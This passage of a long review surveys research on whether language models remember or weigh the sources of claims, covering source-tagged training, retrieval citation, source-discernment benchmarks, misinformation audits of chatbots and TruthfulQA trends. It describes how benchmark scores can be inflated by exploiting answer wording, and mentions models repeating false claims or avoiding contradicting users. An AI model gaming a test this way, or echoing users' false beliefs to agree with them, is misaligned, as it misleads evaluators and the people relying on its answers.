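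That figure probably overstates how much the models remember. The datasets covered subjects as different as medical advice and invented authors, so a model could often choose the right tag by recognizing the subject. A separate classifier with only 1 billion parameters, which had no memory of the main model's training, did slightly better, at about 98%. Mo and colleagues argue against this explanation because their models still chose the right tags when they had to answer with a single letter. But the models could still recognize the subject from the questions.

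Developers can also use the tags to block a dataset. If a dataset's tag is in the prompt, the model refuses nearly all questions related to that dataset and almost none of the others. This would stop a model from repeating a forum's claim about knuckles, but the model would refuse the question even if it had also learned the right answer from a journal.

On held-out questions from TruthfulQA, one of the five datasets, the tagged Llama model scored 79.0% and a model trained without tags scored 72.3%. Both had trained on true answers to similar questions, so neither had to overcome an unreliable source. The tagged model also trained on more than one version of each example, which may explain its higher score.

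In another test by Mo and colleagues, each question required facts from two tagged sources, and a model passed if both tags appeared at least once in ten attempts. The Llama model named both sources 99.6% of the time, but only 30.1% of its answers were correct.

### What models remember without being taught

The closest evidence that models remember sources without being taught to concerns when they learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of facts, one after another, each about different people under random aliases. A probe trained on the model's internal activity could distinguish people in the first set from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people the probe had not been trained on.

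With further fine-tuning, the model itself could correctly report the training stage of new aliases about 80% of the time. The information therefore existed before anyone taught the model to report it. It also faded slowly, and after 30 more passes through all the facts in mixed order, the probe was still right about 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

The model may retain something closer to the freshness of its training on a text than to the text's source. Training again on an old set moved that set to the "most recent" position, and training longer on a set pushed it further in that direction. Even an exact date would help against popular errors only if developers trained the model on reliable and unreliable documents at different times, and they normally mix them.

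Identifying an answer's source from outside the model is also difficult. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and tried to work out which article each answer came from. The best standard search method put a correct article in its top ten results 37.3% of the time. A ranking system trained for the task raised this to 52.2%.

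### Telling a document from memory

Models do much better at the easier task of telling whether an answer came from a document in the prompt or from what they already knew. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on this. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a simple question, and then reported where its answer had come from. If the document said that the capital of France is Tokyo and the model answered "Tokyo", it should report the document as its source. If the document was about snow and the model answered "Paris", it should report its own knowledge.

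In most conditions, the models gave the expected answer and source in at least 92% of runs. The researchers then tested how the models did this, keeping only those runs. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token, which later tokens can draw on. After the model had answered, the researchers changed some of these results before asking about the source:

- Removing or replacing the stored results for the document changed none of the reports.
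- Replacing the stored results for the question and answer with those from a run that had used the other source changed every report, although the visible text stayed the same.

The reports therefore depended on a trace left while the model was answering, not simply on checking the document again. In two of the models, the researchers found a pattern in this trace and altered it while the model was answering. This changed which source the answer came from in 51% to 85% of cases, depending on the model and the direction of the change. But the trace might record that a relevant document was available, that the model used it, or both.

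Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) give further evidence of such a trace in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*. They first checked whether three models could recall a name without seeing a passage about it. They removed the name from the passage if a model could recall it, so that the model had to use its memory, and left the name in otherwise. Simple probes distinguished the two cases with F1 scores of up to 0.96, compared with at most 0.68 for classifiers that saw only the text.

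Models made up to about 70% more errors when they relied on an irrelevant passage but needed their memory, and about 30% more when they relied on memory but needed the passage. But many answers were wrong even when the model used the right source.

Citations are less informative than these internal traces. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) found that models above 1.5 billion parameters attached a citation to 89% to 100% of the answers they had drawn from memory.

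Identifying which training document a claim came from is harder than telling whether it came from a document in the prompt or from memory. The second task has only two possible answers, and the model has just processed the document. The first requires choosing among millions of texts that the model no longer has access to and whose effects on its weights overlap. If a model repeats the arthritis myth and gives "my own knowledge" as the source, that is accurate, but the reader still can't tell whether the knowledge came from a forum or a journal.

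### Who said which word?

Psychologists use the term "reality monitoring" for distinguishing what one imagined from what one perceived. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* adapts a human test of this ability for six open models. In some trials, the model copied the second word of a pair. In others, it saw only the first word and made up the second. It then had to identify whether it had made up the second word.

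When asked about a word's source immediately, the models recognized their own words 100% of the time. Their accuracy on supplied words ranged from about 48% to 100%, mainly because some models had failed to copy the word correctly. In a second experiment, the models completed 10 or 20 pairs before being asked about any sources. Without feedback, accuracy was 38% for their own words and 76% for supplied words.

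Most of the models could barely tell the two kinds of word apart and tended to answer "supplied", an error that people also make, so the 76% does not mean that they remembered supplied words well. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, was a clear exception. Telling the models whether they were right brought accuracy to about 57% for both kinds of word, but one model began to reverse its answers. In the delayed test, the models' confidence also did not indicate whether they were right.

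Both parts of the delayed test took place in one conversation, so the words should still have been available to the model. Larger current models may do better. But if a model can fail to identify who supplied a word a few turns earlier, it is unlikely, without special training, to identify the website where it learned a fact.

### Naming a source is not discounting it

Khalifa and colleagues trained their model to answer first and cite afterwards. Its probability of giving a particular answer and source is

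P(answer, source | question) = P(answer | question) × P(source | question, answer)

Improving the second factor makes the citations more accurate. It doesn't necessarily change the first factor, which determines whether the answer is true.

In the earlier example of forums and journals, a model gave the knuckle-cracking myth a probability of 86% when asked a bare question. If the model then named a forum as the most likely kind of source for the myth, it would be right 99.8% of the time. It would still usually repeat the myth, despite this nearly perfect source memory. Cutting the forum's weight to a hundredth would lower the myth's probability to about 10%, but citation training doesn't require the model to do this.

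No published study appears to have measured both how well a model cites its training sources and how well it resists popular errors. Huang and colleagues come closest, since they report answers and citations side by side, but they did not test a case where unreliable documents outnumbered reliable ones.

Researchers could test this by extending the web address test described earlier, in which unreliable sites outnumber reliable ones on each myth. They would train one more model with the real addresses and give it practice citing them. They would then record whether each answer is true and whether the cited site made the claim.

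*DataDignity* includes "anti-documents", which keep an article's subject and style but remove or change the facts that answer the questions. Adding these as a control would show whether a model remembers who made a claim or only which sites cover the subject.

If this model cited the unreliable sites accurately but repeated their claims as often as the model trained with addresses alone, learning to cite would not have helped it resist their errors. The researchers could then ask it to name the most reliable site it can recall on the subject before it answers. If its answers improved, that would suggest the model had useful source memory but did not use it by default.

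Researchers could also tell the models, after training, that a site that had seemed reliable had been making things up. Five-year-olds who remembered which speaker had made a claim could revise their beliefs in a similar situation. A model with usable source memory should likewise drop that site's claims and keep what it had learned elsewhere.

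## Weighing sources supplied at the time of answering

A model that can't recall where it learned a claim can still weigh sources if they are in the prompt. In retrieval attribution, a search program finds passages that match the user's question and adds them to the prompt with their sources named, usually by web address. The model then writes an answer and cites the passage that supports each statement. Unlike a citation from memory, such a citation points to text the model has just processed, so a reader can check it.

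Retrieval attribution requires a model only to weigh sources when it answers, but deployed systems have sometimes failed to do this. Soon after Google began putting AI summaries above its search results in 2024, some summaries recommended adding glue to pizza and eating rocks. According to *The SMeL Test*, the system had apparently treated joking Reddit posts and articles from The Onion, a satirical site, as factual.

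### Why a citation can support a false answer

A citation shows that an answer agrees with a passage, but the passage may be wrong. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. If someone asks who holds the office today and the model copies that name, its answer is faithful to the source but false.

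Huang separates three points where retrieval can fail: what the system searches for, which sources it treats as reliable, and which retrieved passages the model uses. A failure at any of them can produce the same wrong answer. To tell them apart, researchers can give the model a verified passage, replace it with a plausible false one, or move it to another place in the prompt.

Making a model follow its passages more closely can even make it less accurate. One family of methods compares the model's predictions with and without the passage, and scores each candidate word w by

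score(w) = a × log p(w | with passage) − b × log p(w | without passage)

The weights a and b control how strongly the method favors words that the passage made more likely. Suppose someone asks a model what knuckle cracking causes. Without a passage, the model gives "nothing" a probability of 60% and "arthritis" 10%. With a forum post that repeats the myth, it gives each 40%. If a is 2 and b is 1, the method turns these even odds into 6 to 1 in favor of arthritis, which makes the answer more likely to match the post but also more likely to be false.

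### WebGPT and GopherCite

Two early systems showed that attributing answers to retrieved sources is promising but has this weakness. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to search, follow links and collect quotations in a simple text-based browser, then write an answer that cited them. The model first learned by imitating people who used the same browser. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that a model of human preferences scored highest.

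That version was truthful on about 75% of TruthfulQA questions, and both truthful and informative on about 54%. GPT-3 alone scored 58% and 21% with the careful-professor prompt, so WebGPT gave fewer false answers and fewer that were true but uninformative. It still scored well below the human baseline, partly because it sometimes quoted unreliable sites. The comparison also doesn't show how much the sources helped, since WebGPT had gained both a search engine and training on human preferences.

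Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind took a similar approach with GopherCite, which they described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022). The system searched the web with Google and backed each answer with an exact quotation. Human raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it.

On TruthfulQA, raters judged roughly 60% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only a little over 20% were true by the benchmark's standard. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, for example, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan.

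GopherCite's training rewarded answers that a quotation supported, and quotations that support popular errors are easy to find. Training of this kind does little to make a system keep searching once it finds a page that repeats the error. GopherCite is far less capable than current models, but a newer model's answer can also be supported by a source and still be false. Any system that learns only to match its answers to its sources will be about as accurate as the sources it picks.

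### One claim against the model's own answer

Learn2Discern is a test of whether models pick well. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, designed it to measure whether a model changes its mind more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one. Each trial works as follows:

1. The researchers ask a question with a numerical answer, such as the teacher-to-pupil ratio in Haiti in 1984, and record the model's reply.
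2. They multiply the true answer by a third, a half, one, two or three to produce a claim.
3. They tell the model that a particular news site said the answer is this figure, and ask what it thinks now.
4. They measure how far the model's answer moved.

The 4,248 questions came from trivia collections, tests of common knowledge, real search queries, World Bank statistics and a long-running survey of American opinion. Ashkinaze and colleagues attributed the claims to 132 real news sites, whose reliability scores combined several established ratings. They chose equal numbers of sites at each combination of three popularity levels and two reliability levels to separate the effects of popularity and reliability.

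The main measure, source discernment, is the rank correlation between a site's reliability and how far the model moved. A score of 1 means the model always moved further for the more reliable site, and 0 means reliability made no difference. Across 13 models and about 670,000 trials, the correlation was 0.03 for reliability and 0.07 for popularity. Popularity had slightly more influence, but even it accounts for only about half a percent of the variation in rank.

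The size of a change depends heavily on the question, so a correlation across such different questions could hide a real effect. Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of trials with the same question and the same distortion. The more reliable site moved the model further in only 51% to 52% of these pairs, with ties counted as half. Because models left their answers unchanged in nearly half of all trials, this figure may understate how much the source matters when a model does change its answer.

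The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 (each of these three also in a "mini" version), Mixtral 8x7B, and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Later models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna were not tested, so the scores do not describe the best current systems. However, newer models within the set showed little sign of improvement. GPT-5 scored 0.032 for source discernment, compared with 0.06 for the older GPT-4o.

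Newer models improved in a different way. Ashkinaze and colleagues also measured whether models moved further when a claim would bring them closer to the truth. They calculated the improvement a claim offered as

improvement = |first answer − truth| − |claim − truth|

and correlated it with how far the model moved. GPT-5 had the best score, 0.22, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.25, which means that it tended to move further for the more harmful claims. When GPT-5's first answer was right and the claim was wrong, it kept its answer 92% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so 58% of the time. A model can evidently get better at rejecting false claims by knowing more about the subject, without getting better at judging who made them.

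The table shows what happened across all the trials.

| Model's first answer | What it did after the claim | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Kept it | 28.3% |
| Right | Abandoned it | 8.2% |
| Wrong | Moved toward the truth | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Moved away from the truth | 22.1% |
| Wrong | Did not move | 20.1% |

When a model's initial answer was wrong, the claims made it worse slightly more often than they improved it. Models also made better use of claims on subjects where they were already most accurate. Retrieval may therefore help least on the subjects where models are least accurate.

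### Judging a source and using the judgment

A model with low source discernment may lack information about which sites are reliable, or may have it and not use it. To distinguish these possibilities, Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate each site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering, and told them to change their answers more for more reliable sites. The ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with established reliability scores, so the models had some information about which sites were reliable.

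With this prompt, source discernment rose to 0.089. It was 0.46 when measured against the models' own ratings instead of the established scores. The models therefore misjudged some sites and only partly acted on their own judgments.

The correlation of 0.46 may be too high, because the prompt showed each claim before asking for the rating. A model that judged the figure implausible might have rated the site lower and also moved its answer less. The correlation would then partly reflect the claim's plausibility rather than the model's information about the site. Bovens and Hartmann's listeners likewise lose trust in a witness who makes an unlikely claim.

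Another prompt, which asked for a step-by-step Bayesian update, also improved source discernment, but models updated too much overall and abandoned more of their correct answers.

The models may have ignored the sites because they had only the user's word for what the sites had said. To check this, the researchers told GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini that a web search had verified the claim, or presented the claim as a search result. Source discernment remained between 0.002 and 0.037 and did not differ significantly from zero. The models did not run a search or read a full page, so the test covers only the last step of retrieval.

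### Two claims side by side

Other studies have found much stronger source preferences. *Whose Facts Win?* gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place or product, such as a date of birth. The models then had to choose between the two values. The researchers compared each choice with and without source names:

preference = P(answer A | sources named) − P(answer A | no sources)

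Every model favored a claim with a named source over one without. When both claims had sources, 11 of the 13 models preferred either kind of institution (government agencies or newspapers) to either kind of individual (ordinary people or social media users). Government agencies ranked highest overall. Models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. The agencies and newspapers were invented, so the models must have been responding to the type of source, not to any record of accuracy.

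Repetition reversed the preference. The researchers set one table from a government agency against social media claims in three ways:

| Social media side | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 34 points |
| Two users, named above a single table | 6 points |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30 points |

Under the log-odds rule, a second user who reached the same view independently should add weight to a claim, but a second copy from the same user should not. The models did nearly the opposite, responding strongly to repeated text and only weakly to an extra user's name. This resembles the illusory truth effect, and it matters for popular errors because searches often return several pages that repeat the same myth.

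Telling models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer when a table appeared twice as when it appeared once. This training, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, cut the effect of repeating a claim with no named source from 46 points to 10. The preference for government sources over unnamed ones also weakened, from 30 points to 22.

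*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* found that language models strongly prefer some real news outlets over others. The researchers showed 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlets' names, and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. Larger models had stronger preferences and largely agreed with one another. In a similar test with research papers, the models chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for health papers but only 19% of the time for computer vision papers, so they had apparently learned that a source's authority depends on the subject.

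These preferences can be hard to override. Telling the models to disregard the sources of real news stories had little effect. The preferences can also depend on superficial features of a source's name. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% under its handle on X.

### What happens when the only source is a bad one

*The SMeL Test* is the most useful of these studies for comparing designs, because it tested the same models on both single dubious claims and pairs of conflicting ones. GPT-4o wrote documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopedia Britannica to 4chan and fan fiction. Each document came with a web address and some irrelevant pages. The models were told to ignore sources they couldn't trust.

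In the first task, the only document with an answer came from an unreliable source, so the model should have declined to answer. In the second, a reliable source gave a different answer from the unreliable one. In the third, the model had to write a factual summary based on both sources. The table gives the error rates with 4chan as the unreliable source and, in the second and third tasks, Britannica as the reliable one.

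| Model | 4chan alone | 4chan contradicts Britannica | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 18% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 10% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 3% | 7% |
| o4-mini | 96% | 1% | 24% |
| o3 | 99% | 1% | 41% |

OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, nearly always chose Britannica's claim over 4chan's when the two disagreed, so it could recognize the better source. But when 4chan was its only source, it repeated 4chan's claim almost every time.

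The summaries show another way this knowledge can go unused. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning labeled a document as fan fiction and included a warning against relying on it, but the summary still mentioned a grant program that appeared only in that document.

The researchers also tested the models on pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from a site that fact-checkers had marked as unreliable. They added an invented detail to each article that conflicted with the one in the other. The articles differed less in style than Britannica and 4chan do, and the models made more errors. GPT-4o failed to give the Reuters version 29% of the time, compared with an average of 20% on the artificial documents.

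### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from whether the experiments give the model two conflicting claims or a single claim that conflicts with an answer it has already learned. Suppose attributing a claim to a newspaper instead of a social media user adds 0.5 to its log-odds. If two conflicting claims start out equally likely, the newspaper's claim rises from 50% to 62%, and a model that always gives its most likely answer will choose it every time. If a single claim starts at 5% because the model has learned a different answer, the same 0.5 raises it only to about 8%, and the model's answer doesn't change.

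*Whose Facts Win?* and the study of real outlets used pairs of claims or stories that differed in little besides their sources. Learn2Discern set one claim against the model's memory, so the answer also depended on the model's confidence in its first answer and on how plausible the new figure looked. The SMeL Test supports this explanation, since errors fell sharply when a reliable source was present. Its subjects were invented, though, so the alternative to trusting a lone source was to admit ignorance rather than give a remembered answer.

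The number of claims can't be the only reason. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) reports that when a single false claim contradicted something the model knew, whether the model accepted it depended heavily on how the prompt presented it. Qwen2.5-7B accepted a false color 90% of the time when the prompt said something like "The grass is definitely purple", but only 14% of the time when the prompt called the claim an unverified rumor.

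To test whether the model's internal representation of authority contributed to this choice, Shih and colleagues also swapped part of the model's internal activity between matched high- and low-authority prompts. This reproduced 68% of the difference in Qwen, 56% in a Llama model and 30% in an OLMo model, while random swaps did almost nothing. The mechanism was fairly specific to the task, however, since the activity pattern found with questions about colors had much less effect on questions about what objects are made of.

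Models can also use a source's track record to judge its claims. In one experiment, *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* showed six models the past river forecasts of two villagers, one right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10 of 20. The models then rated new forecasts, seeing only one villager's endorsement at a time. All six gave more credence to forecasts endorsed by the more accurate villager, by 15.5 to 41.1 points out of 100.

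If both outcomes were equally likely beforehand, the claims should be about 90% and 50% likely to be true, a difference of 40 points. Qwen3.5-27B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close, with differences of 41 and 38 points, while GPT-5's was 19. Five of the models also gave the better forecaster more credence on the natural causes of other village events, but hardly any more on explanations involving spirits.

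GPT-5 was also tested in Learn2Discern, where a site's reliability had almost no effect on its answers. The difference is most likely because the forecasting prompt included the forecasters' records, whereas Learn2Discern gave only the site's name, so the model had to recall how reliable the site was. The model also had no remembered answer to stick to in the forecasting task. Shih and colleagues' result suggests that the wording matters even when the model does remember an answer, though "unverified rumor" is a much plainer warning than the name of an obscure news site.

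This suggests that models will resist popular errors best when a search returns a reliable correction alongside the myth, or when the prompt includes information about how reliable each source is. They will do worst when only the myth appears, or when it appears many times.

### A strong preference can be a bad one

Models could also rely on sources too much. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on web searches for products, hotels and research papers. They compared pairs of items where one met every requirement the other met, plus one more.

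When models picked only one of two items, they picked the worse one 68% of the time if it came from a site they preferred and the better one came from a site they avoided. They picked the worse one 2% of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral. Song and colleagues also swapped the site names on identical items, and the models still chose an item more often when it carried a preferred name.

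Some of these preferences are hard to justify. All 12 models favored Walmart, but only two favored Target, a similar store. In a training experiment, models learned to prefer a site that appeared more often with the better item, much as the models in the random-tag experiments learned to rely on a tag that predicted correct answers. Giving the models details that were missing from the listings weakened the preference, which suggests that they had been using the site's name to guess those details.

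Song and colleagues did not test conflicting factual claims, but their results show that making models more sensitive to sources would not necessarily make them more accurate. To be more accurate, a model has to prefer sources that are reliable on the question at hand, and set that preference aside when there is better evidence.

### Source labels and reliability scores in retrieval

Developers have tried to build source information into retrieval systems. Astute RAG, for example, has a model generate text about a question from memory, then groups this text and the retrieved passages by which claims agree. It labels each piece of text as coming from retrieval or from the model's memory. This is meant to stop the system from treating repetition as confirmation, since several web pages may copy one article and several answers from memory may repeat one error.

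Huang reports that when the developers removed the labels, accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, but rose by 0.7 points on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Overall, the labels improved accuracy by 0.6 points. The rest of the system stayed the same, so this comparison isolates the effect of the labels better than comparing two complete systems would. But the label "retrieved" doesn't show whether a page is from a medical journal or a forum, so we can't infer much from the small gain about labels that do.

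A more recent method weights retrieved information by its estimated reliability. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, designed it for questions that require several steps of reasoning, where one false statement can spoil everything that follows. It works roughly like this:

1. A model breaks each document into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "knuckle cracking; causes; arthritis".
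2. Another model gives each statement a credibility score.
3. When a question arrives, the system ranks the statements by a combination of credibility and relevance to the question, and keeps the best ones.
4. It links these into chains of reasoning, with a new search at each step, and passes the best chains to the model that writes the answer.

Jiang and colleagues added deliberately misleading text to three sets of questions, and ReliableRAG outperformed existing methods on all of them. The finer scoring can catch one false statement in a mostly accurate document, where a single score for the whole document would miss it.

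However, the credibility score applies to the statement, not its publisher, so the system is closer to a plausibility check than to source tracking. It can only be as good as the scoring model. If that model had absorbed the knuckle myth, it would rate the myth as credible and might filter out the correction. ReliableRAG therefore seems better suited to catching false claims that conflict with what models have already learned than to correcting errors that models share with the public.

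### How often search assistants repeat false claims

NewsGuard, which sells its ratings of news sites, regularly tests whether commercial chatbots repeat false claims in the news. Its January 2026 audit, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), found that 11 chatbots repeated ten such claims more than 28% of the time. The chatbots included ChatGPT-5.2, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity.

The rate at which ten chatbots repeated false claims had earlier risen from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). The Decoder reports that in August 2025 Claude repeated 10% of the claims and Gemini about 17%. Perplexity, which had debunked every claim a year earlier, repeated almost half.

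Between those two audits, companies gave chatbots access to the web and made them less likely to decline a question. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that both changes made the chatbots more useful but also led them to amplify more misinformation. A chatbot that declines to answer can't repeat a false claim, and the audits can't separate the effect of fewer refusals from that of web access. The claims also change from one audit to the next, so a fall from 35% to 28% may not mean that the chatbots improved.

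A larger set of questions produced more favorable results in August 2026. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put these questions to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*).

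All the stories in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. Fresh propaganda differs from an old myth because a model may have learned nothing about a recent event in training, and few reliable pages may exist when someone first asks about it. By contrast, medical journals have published corrections of the knuckle myth for years, so a search is more likely to find one.

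In September 2026, NewsGuard also published an audit of the sites that seven chatbots cited in 168 answers about American elections. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one site that looked like a local newspaper but had ties to a political group. Citing such a site does not make an answer false. But only one of the 168 answers identified a cited site as partisan, so readers of the other answers that cited such sites could see the publication's name but not who was behind it.

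## How models answering from memory resist popular errors

Chatbots often answer without searching. If a model can resist popular errors from memory, and nobody labeled the sources in its training text, then explicit labels aren't necessary. At least one model has come close to human accuracy on a version of TruthfulQA. This result has several possible explanations, some of which have little to do with truthfulness.

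### TruthfulQA scores since 2021

Researchers have run TruthfulQA in different ways, so its scores show only a rough trend. The table combines the original GPT-3 results from Lin and colleagues with later figures from *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) and *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025).

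| Model | Truthful | How researchers ran the test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (tested in 2021), default prompt | 20% | Written answers, judged by people |
| GPT-3, careful-professor prompt | 58% | Written answers, judged by people |
| LLaMA 65B (tested in 2023) | 57% | Written answers, judged by a trained model |
| OpenAI's Davinci-003 (tested in 2023) | 60% | Written answers, judged by a trained model |
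| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct (released in 2024) | 62.9% | No worked examples in the prompt |
| Qwen2 72B Instruct (released in 2024) | 67.0% | No worked examples in the prompt |

Davinci-003's answers were both truthful and informative 59% of the time, compared with 21% for GPT-3 with the careful-professor prompt, so models did not improve just by declining more questions.

In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (January 2025), Evans, Chua and Lin judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human accuracy on a new two-choice version of the benchmark. The open models they tested did worse. Results for later flagship models are scarce. In May 2026, the top score on one public leaderboard was 66.9%, from Granite 3.3, which has only 8 billion parameters, so the leaderboard probably leaves out most of the strongest models.

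The trend of larger models doing worse began to break down soon after Lin and colleagues reported it. They added results for three new model families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, and the largest models in each did better on the multiple-choice version of their test than somewhat smaller ones. The improvement with size was slow. They extrapolated from OpenAI's InstructGPT results that a model with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48%, though they expected faster progress in practice.

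By 2023, the trend had also reversed in at least one family of base models. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA answered 47% of questions truthfully, and the 65-billion-parameter version answered 57%. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reports that recent base models generally improve with size, but leaves open whether this holds for written answers without worked examples. Some small models are still exceptions. In the web-address experiments by Gao and colleagues, the largest standard model scored lower than the smallest.

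### Guessing the answer from its wording

Many of the published scores come from multiple-choice versions, which a model can partly solve without knowing the facts. In the original multiple-choice version, each question has one true answer and several false ones, some of which paraphrase each other. If two options say in different words that a song is about marijuana, neither can be the only correct answer. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) calculated that a model using simple rules like this could in theory get 79.6% of the questions right without seeing them.

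The two-choice version removes this problem by pairing each true answer with one false answer of similar length and format. Evans and colleagues found that nearly all models scored higher on it than on the original, and took this as a sign that models had not exploited the extra options. But a model that guesses at random would get half of the two-choice questions right and only about a fifth of the originals, so scores should rise on the new version whether or not models had exploited those options.

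The wording of an answer still partly predicts whether it is true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of each answer, such as its length, how much it hedges and how many negations it contains. The classifier picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. True answers to questions about myths often say that something does not happen, and without the negation count, the classifier's accuracy fell to 62.5%.

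This could greatly inflate a score. Suppose a model gets 80% of the two-choice questions right. If it guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer, it knows 60% of the answers. If it instead uses the wording in those cases, and is right 68.9% of the time, it knows only about 36%.

Namjoo and colleagues then removed the pairs that most reinforced these cues. On the remaining 476 of the 790 pairs, the classifier's accuracy was 52.2%, close to chance. Fourteen open models ranked in much the same order on the cleaned set as on the full one, so wording probably doesn't explain most of the differences between them. But the remaining questions are all old and public, and models may have been trained on them.

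Strict answer formats can also make a model look worse than it is. *TriEval* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku scored zero on 30 TruthfulQA questions because it wrote explanations when the test required single letters.

### Newer tests of misconceptions

Phare, a test from the company Giskard, avoids several of these faults. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) used it to test 17 models for false claims, social bias and harmful content. Its section on false claims includes tasks on debunking and resisting misinformation. Models write their own answers, and people check the test items. According to *Phare LLM Benchmark*, about 6,000 of the items are private, which makes them less likely to leak into training text.

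In December 2025, Giskard (2025) reported that none of the newest flagship models was significantly more factual than its predecessor from 18 months earlier. The result comes from the company's own test, which doesn't cover models released in 2026, but it suggests that high TruthfulQA scores may overstate how much models have improved.

*Cancer-Myth*, a 2026 conference paper, tests whether models correct false assumptions in patients' questions. A similar question about knuckles would be "Which exercises will reverse the arthritis I got from cracking my knuckles?" Experts checked all 585 questions in the test. None of the models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, corrected the false assumption more than 43% of the time.

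The questions were designed to be difficult, so models probably do better with ordinary patients. The models generally answered real patients' questions accurately, which suggests that they often fail to apply what they know when a question is based on a myth. Under the persona hypothesis, such a question might make a model answer as someone who shares the belief would. A model trained to be agreeable might also avoid contradicting the patient.

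### Why did scores improve?

**Better training text** is one possible cause. DeepMind's Gopher was one of the three families in which the largest models improved, and its developers had filtered its pretraining text more heavily for high-quality, scientific sources. Gopher differed from GPT-3 in other ways too, so its results don't isolate the effect of filtering. Gao and colleagues ran more controlled experiments, in which selecting documents with a quality classifier raised the TruthfulQA score slightly. If filtering helps because it removes unreliable sites, developers are tracking sources for the model.

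The web may also contain more corrections of these myths than it once did. TruthfulQA cites Wikipedia's list of common misconceptions for its answer about knuckles, and articles that debunk the arthritis claim often include the same question. A model trained on enough of these articles could learn the right answer from frequency alone, and the arthritis claim would no longer be an imitative falsehood for that model. None of these studies measured how often the true and false answers appear in newer training text.

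Post-training seems to have a large effect, but not always a good one. Evans and colleagues note that base models score well below chat models of similar general ability. But *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that training on human preferences reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA by 25% on average, mostly because of the supervised fine-tuning stage. People may prefer answers for reasons other than truth, and fine-tuning examples may not demonstrate truthfulness.

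Feedback that rewards factual answers has had better results. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) used automatically generated preferences about facts, and TruthfulQA scores rose for four of five models, by 0.8 to 5.4 points. *TruthRL* (2025) used reinforcement learning that treats correct answers, false answers and admissions of uncertainty differently. This method produced fewer false answers than the methods it was compared with on several sets of factual questions, but the paper did not test popular myths.

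**Reasoning before answering** helps a model check a claim it has been shown. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025), models judged sentences in which one fact, such as a person's birthplace, might have been changed. Asking GPT-4 Turbo to think step by step raised its accuracy from 59.9% to 74.0%. But reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) found that step-by-step prompting changed three models' accuracy by about two points at most on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* also found that reasoning models were less inclined than other models to judge any statement true, but more inclined than people.

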